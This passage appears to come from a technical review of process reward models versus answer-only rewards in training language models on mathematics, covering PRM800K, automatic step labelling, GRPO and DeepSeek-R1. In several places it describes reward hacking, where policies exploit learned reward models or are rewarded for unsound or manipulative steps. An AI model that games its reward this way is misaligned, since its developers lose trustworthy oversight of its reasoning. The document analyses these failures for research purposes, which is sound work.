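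- One received step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it judged wrong.
- One received a single label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it found no wrong step.
- One received a single label per solution from the answer key.

A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave a negative label more than a 20% probability. The large PRM supplied the labels for both of the first two reward models, so they differed only in whether those labels showed where the first mistake was.

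The reward model trained on step labels chose the right answer most often, whatever the amount of training data. The one trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, and the one trained on the answer key came last. Knowing where a mistake occurs and removing the false positives therefore each helped. This comparison is the study's best evidence for process supervision because it holds the solutions fixed. But it doesn't compare costs, and the large PRM could label steps cheaply only because people had already labelled 800,000 of them.

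The researchers used the same method to measure the benefit of active learning. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and they built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong ones it scored highest. They estimated that matching the results with randomly chosen solutions would take about 2.6 times as many labels. The estimate comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the result for the largest actively chosen set fell slightly below its line. When they also retrained the small PRM during collection, as OpenAI had done when collecting human labels, training became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the final reward models were no better.

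### Why the result differed from DeepMind's

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepMind's 2022 finding to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a reward model with a little process supervision performed about as well as one with a lot of outcome supervision, which matches that finding. With more step labels, process supervision performed better. The advantage also appeared in the smaller models, so the researchers do not think it depended on the size of GPT-4.

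*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the PRM's advantage to the extra information in its labels. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling another one as wrong adds little information. The PRM's labels identify the step that caused the failure, while the ORM has to infer it from among perhaps twenty steps.

This explanation is plausible, and DeepMind's PRM had few labels. But the two studies also used different problems, models and methods of building PRMs, and no experiment varied only the number of human labels, from DeepMind's level to OpenAI's.

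Lee and colleagues trained mathematics reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K. PRMs did better than outcome reward models when both output only a score, which reproduces OpenAI's main result with other models. When the reward models were trained to write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict, the outcome version did slightly better than the process version. The advantage of step labels may therefore shrink when a reward model can reason about where the mistake is.

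They also found a weakness in labelling only up to the first mistake. PRMs trained this way treat everything after a mistake as wrong, so they tend to reject solutions in which the model corrects an earlier mistake. In a mathematics benchmark with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer, and PRMs were particularly inaccurate on these. Longer solutions also give a PRM more chances to reject a sound step. Under some assumptions about its errors, Lee and colleagues proved that a PRM's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on length. GPT-4's solutions in 2023 were short compared with the long, self-correcting reasoning of later models.

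### Was the alignment tax negative?

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", to which OpenAI added "at least in the math domain" in its announcement. The researchers argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that developers might adopt it without needing to be persuaded because it also worked better. Both the researchers and OpenAI said that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

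The experiments measured only one kind of performance. OpenAI's announcement opens by saying that it trained a model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning, but the model that wrote the solutions was not trained on those rewards. Lightman and colleagues say in the paper that they deliberately left out training that model with RL, which they call a natural next step. The safety argument is about what happens when a policy is trained on step rewards, so the experiments did not test it.

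OpenAI's researchers also did not measure safety. They graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers. The PRM probably chose solutions with a lower trace error, given how it scored them, but the study has no figure for this. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for seeking methods that improve both safety and capability, but it acknowledges that robust ones do not yet exist in practice and warns against presenting capability gains as safety work.

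A reward model that works well for best-of-N selection may still work poorly for RL training. Best-of-N selection picks from the solutions of a fixed generator, which resemble those the reward model was trained on. In RL, if the reward model overrates some kind of solution, the policy learns to produce it more often, and may start producing solutions unlike any the reward model was trained on.

OpenAI's PRM made exploitable errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The correct count is 10 favourable outcomes out of 30, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one. The generator counted only 5, and the PRM accepted the solution. In best-of-N selection,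 a mistake like this affects only the answer to that problem, but in RL it can train the generator to repeat the error.

Researchers use KL distance to measure how far optimisation has moved a model's output distribution from where it started. For best-of-N selection, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives this distance as log N − (N − 1)/N. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 6.5 for N = 1,860, so the distance grows slowly even when N increases greatly. In RL, the distance keeps growing as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL needed more KL distance than best-of-N both to improve the model and to start exploiting the reward model. Best-of-N can therefore still lead to reward hacking, but it usually stops at a smaller KL distance.

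RL also needs more than a good ranking. Best-of-N selection needs only the best solution to come first, by however small a margin. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that RL needs the reward model to spread out the scores of solutions the policy is likely to write. If these solutions all get nearly the same score, RL learns very slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, used reward models for human preferences instead of PRMs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicted results better for best-of-N than for a standard RL algorithm.

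Some small-scale evidence suggests that OpenAI's result can carry over to training. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small language model solved 33.1% of GSM8K test problems before RL, 53.8% after RL with outcome rewards, and 63.7% after RL with process rewards. One mixture of the two, with 10% process reward, reached only 49.3%, worse than outcome rewards alone, so some of these differences may be noise. At a much larger scale, DeepSeek tried process rewards but abandoned them for outcome rewards.

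The cost of labels is a further problem for the claim. MATH has an answer key, so the ORM could be trained without human labels. The PRM needed about 800,000 human judgements, and selecting solutions with it solved 29 more of the 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues do not report what these judgements cost, though they repeatedly describe human feedback as expensive. Generation costs were equal, since all three selection methods used the same 1,860 solutions per problem. But generating that many solutions to each question would be too expensive for most products, and the PRM's lead was smaller with fewer.

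The labels may also need replacing when the model changes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports that PRM800K was "largely ineffective" for training a PRM for Google's PaLM 2, and that even best-of-N selection easily exploited the PRM. The researchers suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. They judged new human labels too expensive, so they estimated the soundness of each step automatically. The new PRM consistently beat an ORM, but stronger search could exploit it too. When they used it to choose among partial solutions at every step, accuracy on easier problems fell as they searched more. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

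OpenAI's result therefore supports only the claim that, with plentiful human step labels, a PRM chose better mathematics solutions than an ORM did. Process supervision improved performance on that measure but required much more human labelling, and its effect on a trained policy remained unknown.

### MATH since 2023

The 500 test problems became a standard benchmark called MATH-500, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a January leaderboard, lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, scores 88.0%, ten points above OpenAI's 2023 result, without a PRM choosing among 1,860 attempts. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500* lists 99.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Some of the improvement may come from training on the test problems, which have been public for years.

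Vals AI no longer runs MATH-500 on new models. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report a score on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Models now also score near the top on harder competitions with checkable answers. By May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 97% on both AIME, the next stage after the AMC, and HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

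## Step labels produced by models instead of people

OpenAI's 800,000 human step labels were expensive to collect and worked poorly for a model whose solutions looked different from GPT-4's. From late 2023, researchers tried to avoid this expense by having language models label the steps. This made the labels cheap, but most of the early methods inferred them from the final answer, which changed what a reward model learned.

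### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, describes the most influential method. Wang and colleagues defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a model, called the completer, write several endings to the solution from that point, and they compared the answer in each ending with the stored answer. The soft label is the share of endings that reach the right answer, and the hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

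The table applies this to the baker's problem, where the right answer is 3 bags. The counts are invented.

| Solution so far | Endings that reach 3 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct | correct |
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct | incorrect |
| 4 × 12 = 46, then 46 − 30 = 18 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | correct | incorrect |

In the second row, the completer twice restarts after the slip, which is enough for a hard label of "correct". In the third row, the two errors cancel and the completer only has to divide 18 by 6, so a wrong step gets a perfect score. Such cases are uncommon in easy arithmetic. Wang's team found that hard labels matched human ones on 86% of a sample of GSM8K steps.

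The method uses computation instead of paid human labellers. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts. Rollouts from later steps are shorter because less of the solution remains, but if all steps are equally long, the 80 rollouts contain 360 steps in total, or 36 times as much text as the solution itself. PRM800K contains about 75,000 solutions, and labelling that many ten-step solutions would take six million rollouts.

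The resulting PRM helped both in choosing solutions and in training. When choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it picked a correct answer on 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. Wang's team also used the PRM to reward each step in RL, which OpenAI had not tried. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. RL with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two percentage points lower on each benchmark.

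An ORM can learn much the same quantity without the extra rollouts, as *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) explains. If an opening appears in ten training solutions and seven of them reach the right answer, an ORM minimises its squared error by scoring that opening 0.7. The opening would also get a soft label of 0.7 if the same model completed it ten times.

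Yu, Gao and Wang used such a model to choose among partial solutions in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7% of the puzzles this way, compared with 11.7% when it took a majority vote over 100 attempts. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* gives more direct evidence that the rollouts can be redundant. It derives step rewards from a model trained only on outcome labels, and also training that model on the Math-Shepherd step labels brought no further improvement.

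### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

A PRM can be trained on labels that stop at the first mistake, so not every step has to be tested. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used this to reduce computation. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts with a solution whose answer is wrong and runs eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second half. Otherwise it searches the first half. It keeps halving the remaining stretch until only one step is left.

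With *M* steps and *k* rollouts per test, this search takes on the order of *k* log *M* rollouts, while testing every step takes *kM*. Luo's team divided solutions into about 16 pieces, so the search can take four tests and 32 rollouts instead of 16 tests and 128 rollouts. It relies on the assumption that no ending can recover from a mistake. If two early errors cancel, as the baker's do, the search can miss them and mark a later step as the mistake.

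OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree so that later searches can start from them. It prioritizes wrong solutions that branch off from a point where most rollouts succeed, because these contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. OpenAI had chosen convincing wrong solutions for its annotators for a similar reason. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. For a solution split into 16 pieces, halving the search range reduces the work by only about a factor of four, so most of the gain probably came from reusing rollouts.

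The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Google's Gemini Pro went from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500, but a majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes with OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while using a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4. With Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, majority voting reached 54.7%, compared with 57.2% when the votes were weighted with the PRM800K-trained model's scores and 58.2% with OmegaPRM's. In these results, automatic labels were at least as good as human labels for choosing answers, although the human labels were for another model's solutions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a stored answer to every question, which rules out open-ended tasks.

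### Rewarding progress

By late 2024, automatic step rewards had improved on ORMs by only one or two per cent in RL. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that these rewards measured the wrong thing, because a soft label mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. A poor step in a promising solution can therefore score higher than an excellent step in a doubtful one. They proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success instead. A step that lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 gets a reward of −0.05, and one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40 gets +0.20, even though the first solution is still more likely to succeed.

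How much a step changes the chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. If it is the policy being trained, rewarding this change adds nothing to standard RL, which already computes it from the final rewards and makes the same update. Setlur's team therefore measured the change under a second policy, the prover. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can be used to distinguish good steps from bad.

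One way to make a prover is to let the original policy try *K* times and count a success if any attempt works. If the policy succeeds with probability *q*, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. If one step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with a 30% chance, the prover's chances with *K* = 4 are 34% and 76%, so the gap between the steps roughly doubles. With *K* = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap nearly disappears. In the experiments on search, *K* = 4 worked best.

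The final method adds the progress reward to the outcome reward. Setlur's team tested it on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Using it to guide a search through partial solutions to MATH problems gave more than 8% higher accuracy than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions, and took 1.5 to 5 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. In RL with the two smaller models, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with an ORM, and training was five to six times more sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover even for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

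These were the first large gains from automatic step rewards in RL, and they suggest that step rewards can lower the cost of training as well as add to it. The evidence that step rewards help search is less settled. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that search guided by a PRM did no better than best-of-N selection, despite generating considerably more text. The PRM in those tests judged partial solutions less reliably the further they were from completion.

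### What best-of-N scores concealed

The studies so far judged step labels mainly by whether they led to more right answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also tested whether the reward models could find mistakes. The team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different kinds of label and gave them two tests. The first was best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems. The second was ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and is low if either accuracy is low.

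| Source of the step labels | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge (Qwen's data) | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same 860,000 solutions and differ only in how the team labelled them. The PRM trained on a judge's verdicts on each step found errors better than the one trained on completion labels. Human labels worked best, although they were the fewest and covered only MATH problems. The PRM trained on completion labels did well on GSM8K but poorly on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, the PRM trained on Qwen's completions located 12% of errors, while the one trained on human labels located 30%.

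The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests. The other three ranked in opposite orders on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench, though the margins were small. None of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-N selection, which grades only the final answer and so favours PRMs that overlook mistakes. The policy often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, especially on hard problems. A PRM that accepts such a solution gets full credit, while one that rejects it may choose a solution with a wrong answer.

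ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. On average across its four problem sets, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data identified the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the same model trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%. Several publicly available PRMs also gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so they had in effect become outcome reward models.

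To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, and training on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels for the full set. A 7-billion-parameter PRM built this way from a larger pool scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, ahead of the majority vote. This result shows that cheap labels from models need not be worse than PRM800K for teaching a model to find errors, provided a judge reads the steps. But the benefit for final answers remained small. At 72 billion parameters, Qwen's PRM chose right answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for its ORM.

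### Useful steps and endorsed steps

A completion label measures how useful a step is for reaching the stored answer, while a human label records whether an annotator judged the step sound. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the first kind value-based and the second correctness-based. Researchers often use "process reward model" for systems trained on either.

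If the goal is right answers, it may be better to reward steps for usefulness than for correctness. Setlur and colleagues reject the view that step rewards should mainly measure mathematical correctness, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer. In the invented table, the baker's second error, "46 − 30 = 18", raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 1.00. If those counts came from the prover, this false line would earn a progress reward of +0.75, while a correct line from a start of 0.875 could earn at most +0.125.

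The safety argument for process supervision depends on people approving the reasoning itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic expected. Computing step labels from final answers removes that check. If a policy finds an inscrutable or manipulative step that reliably leads to a good score, completions from that step will succeed, so the step will get a high label and be rewarded even though the developer supervises every step.

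Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about approval in foresight. They rank ways of constructing an overseer's approval by how much each depends on results, and they place near the bottom the method of letting the AI system itself finish the task in a simulator and looking at the outcome. They say that with a perfect simulator, this method gives similar incentives to ordinary RL and loses most of the safety benefit. For a written mathematics problem, the simulation is perfect because finishing the task only means writing more text. Setlur's observation that a policy's own progress rewards leave the RL update unchanged is a precise version of this point for one algorithm.

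The loss depends on how often useful steps are unsound. The 86% agreement on GSM8K suggests that the loss is modest in easy arithmetic, and the 3.8% detection rate suggests that it is large when a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake. It may also grow as models improve. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies a bias in completion labels caused by self-correction. When a completer repairs an earlier error, the faulty step gets the credit. A completer that has memorised the answer would cause a similar problem, because it could succeed from almost any step.

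Labels from a judge model that reads the steps are closer to endorsement, because the judge assesses the step itself and people can write the standard it applies. The safety property then depends on whether the judge detects what a careful person would notice, and on whether the policy learns to exploit what the judge misses.

### Label costs in 2026

Two years after *Math-Shepherd*, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) showed that even labels based on answers don't require repeated rollouts. Its method has a model read a step, then measures how much the step raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. Compared with eight rollouts per step, this reduced labelling time by 84% and the amount of generated text by 98%. On PRMBench, another test of finding errors, the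 resulting PRM scored 58.8, against 38.8 for one trained on completion labels. The label still depends on the stored answer, so it measures a step's usefulness in reaching that answer rather than its soundness.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model (PRM) without using stored answers or step labels. They took the solutions in PRM800K, discarded the human labels, and inserted marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps. They used the probabilities that a 14-billion-parameter language model assigned to those marks to judge how plausible each position was as the location of the first error. Scoring several solutions together made these judgements more reliable, and the researchers trained the PRM to find the most plausible positions.

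Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the human labels. The new PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time, and was about as good as supervised PRMs at choosing among eight solutions. When the researchers used it as a reward in RL, the policy still sometimes exploited it, but less often than it exploited a supervised PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues explicitly aim to predict whether a step is correct, not whether it will lead to the answer. However, the language model's existing judgments set the standard of correctness, and no person has endorsed any of the labels.

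Labelling steps with a model also adds little training time for agents, systems that act over many turns. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports timings from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, where a language model annotated the steps of failed attempts during RL. Each round of training took about 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for GiGPO, a method without such annotations. Both ran on shared machines, so the comparison is rough. Generating the policy's attempts took about three quarters of each round, and the number of annotation calls fell from about 116 to 14 per round as the policy failed less often. With so little time added, obtaining labels is no longer a serious obstacle to process supervision in such tasks, if a developer accepts a model's judgement in place of a person's.

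## DeepSeek's move from step rewards to answer-only rewards

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, tried both kinds of reward within a year. In February 2024, its researchers reported that step rewards trained a small mathematics model better than rewards for whole solutions. In January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that learned mainly from whether its answers were right, and the researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They had plenty of experience with step rewards, and Peiyi Wang, the lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, had also worked on the 2024 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on R1, credits Wang and Daya Guo with showing that RL on outcomes leads a model to develop long chains of thought.

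### How GRPO compares attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used in both projects. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. PPO then reinforces attempts that do better than predicted. In GRPO, the policy attempts each question several times, and each attempt is compared with the group's average instead of a prediction. Removing the second network saves a lot of memory and computation.

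If the policy makes *G* attempts at a question and they earn rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>)) / std(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalises KL distance from a reference copy of the model.

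Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts, as it did in DeepSeek's training of R1, and 4 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

Rare results get more weight. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

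The formula gives one number to a whole attempt. If the baker's solution with two cancelling errors is among the four that reach the right answer, each of its false lines gets +1.73, the same as each line in a sound solution.

### Step rewards in DeepSeekMath

Shao's team also designed a version of GRPO for process supervision. A PRM scores every step of every attempt in the group. The program normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all the step scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps in the attempt.

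The table applies both versions to a group of two attempts at the baker's problem, one correct and one with an error in its last line. The PRM scores are invented, and the last column uses a simple check of the answer.

| Attempt and line | PRM score | Normalised score | Advantage from steps | Advantage from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, line 1 | 0.9 | +0.45 | +1.34 | +1.00 |
| Sound, line 2 | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.89 | +1.00 |
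| Sound, line 3 | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +1.00 |
| Slip, line 1 | 0.9 | +0.45 | −1.34 | −1.00 |
| Slip, line 2 | 0.9 | +0.45 | −1.79 | −1.00 |
| Slip, line 3 | 0.1 | −2.24 | −2.24 | −1.00 |

The step version discourages the faulty line most, while the answer version treats all three lines alike. But the step version also discourages the correct first line of the faulty attempt, because that line's sum includes the bad score two lines later.

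An early step therefore gets credit or blame for what follows, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues' policy learned to write easy tests. DeepSeek's step rewards were process supervision but not approval in foresight. Adding up the scores can also reward padding, since an extra line that scores above the group's average raises the advantage of every line before it.

Shao and colleagues compared the two versions by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters and testing it on two benchmarks. Step rewards did better on both, but they published the results as training curves without stating the size of the lead. Whole-solution rewards beat a simpler method that trains the policy on its own right answers and ignores the wrong ones. In their main model, with 7 billion parameters, GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

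Both versions in this comparison used a learned reward model. The whole-solution scores came from a model trained on the results of answer checks, not from the checks themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a learned reward model was more useful when it scored steps. The researchers report no GRPO run rewarded by the plain answer check DeepSeek later adopted, so the experiment can't show whether step scores were more useful than that check. At the time, they still named efficient ways of building better PRMs as one of three important directions for research on reward models.

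### R1-Zero and its two rewards

R1 grew out of an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They skipped the usual stage of imitating written solutions because they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, according to the peer-reviewed paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025).

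R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on the content of the model's reasoning. A program determined the accuracy reward by checking the final answer or testing the model's code. It determined the format reward by checking that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and only later trained a grader for them. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Checking only the answer is therefore a much weaker test of the reasoning on these questions than on questions where the model has to produce a number.

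R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH problems at the highest of five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's attempts also grew longer, and it began to check its work, abandon approaches and try others. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly, but they spread because attempts that contained them reached the right answer more often.

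The base model may have picked up reasoning patterns before RL, because its web training data included some pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2-Math-7B and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Answer-only rewards therefore do not need a base model trained on the output of reasoning models.

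Model size also mattered. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The researchers saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more, although the Qwen2-Math result shows that a small model specialised in mathematics can benefit.

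### What the training cost

R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors. The final R1 took about another 80 hours on the same number. DeepSeek priced each processor at a rental rate of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

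These figures exclude wages, the preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. That is 71 times the number of solutions in PRM800K. The cost averaged less than four cents per attempt, including writing it, grading it and updating the policy.

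At a wage of $20 an hour, four cents buys about seven seconds of a human grader's time. That is too little to read a long solution, and the mathematics examples that DeepSeek later collected for R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens each. A developer who wanted step rewards at this scale would have to train a PRM on a sample of attempts and use it to grade the rest. The relevant comparison is therefore between an answer check that costs almost nothing and a second large model that must read every attempt.

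### Three objections to process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers gave three reasons why process reward models had not worked for them in large-scale RL: steps are hard to define, steps are hard to judge, and a policy learns to exploit a trained reward model.

Steps are fairly easy to define in school mathematics, where a solution divides into lines. They are harder to define in the reasoning of a model like R1-Zero, which contains false starts, repeated checks and changes of plan. It is unclear whether an abandoned idea counts as a step, or whether a line that begins "wait" belongs to the step before it. The divisions are even vaguer in less formal subjects. A developer could still grade each paragraph as a step, so this objection is more about how good step rewards would be than whether they are possible.

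DeepSeek's researchers wrote that automatic labels for reasoning steps may be unsatisfactory and that human labelling does not scale. Shao and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset carefully labelled by humans, are wrong.

Self-correction also makes it hard to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. DeepSeek's researchers noted this when explaining why they preferred GRPO to PPO, since a model writing a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict its earlier text. A PRM trained on completion labels faces a similar difficulty because it has to make much the same prediction as PPO's second network. This objection was stronger in January 2025 than it is now, because labels from judge models have since become cheaper and better at locating errors.

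Finally, DeepSeek's researchers objected that using a learned PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, citing the 2022 study of over-optimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They added that retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole training process.

### Why a learned judge wears out

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect measure of it. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, a policy's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell.

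For RL, they found that the gold score followed a curve of the form *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL distance between the policy and its starting point. α reflects how much the policy gains from early optimisation, and β reflects how quickly exploitation erodes that gain. The curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. A better proxy moves the peak further out, but the curve has a peak whenever β is positive.

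On this account, hacking is inevitable only if training continues for long enough. A developer can stop before the peak or replace the reward model. Shao and colleagues took the second approach in 2024, retraining their reward model on the policy's latest attempts mixed with 10% of the older data. Performance improved markedly, especially in the first of two rounds, but retraining added another expense to every round.

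DeepSeek also saw the effect in its own training, with a reward model that scored the helpfulness of R1's answers. The reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. R1-Zero, whose rewards came from fixed rules, had trained for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty left the policy free to move far from its starting point, which would have been risky with a learned reward model.

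Reward hacking is the most persuasive of the three objections, but it also affects learned reward models that score whole answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied models of this kind, and DeepSeek's own helpfulness example involves one. DeepSeek also declined to use a learned outcome reward model for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. Between the 2024 model and R1-Zero, the company both stopped scoring steps and replaced a learned reward model with a fixed rule, so comparing the two projects doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

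In practice, the choice between step and answer rewards is hard to separate from the choice between a learned judge and a fixed rule, because in mathematics a fixed rule can check an answer far more easily than it can check a line of reasoning. A developer who rewards steps will usually need a learned judge, and so will face over-optimisation that a developer who rewards only answers can avoid.

### How much weight the failure can bear

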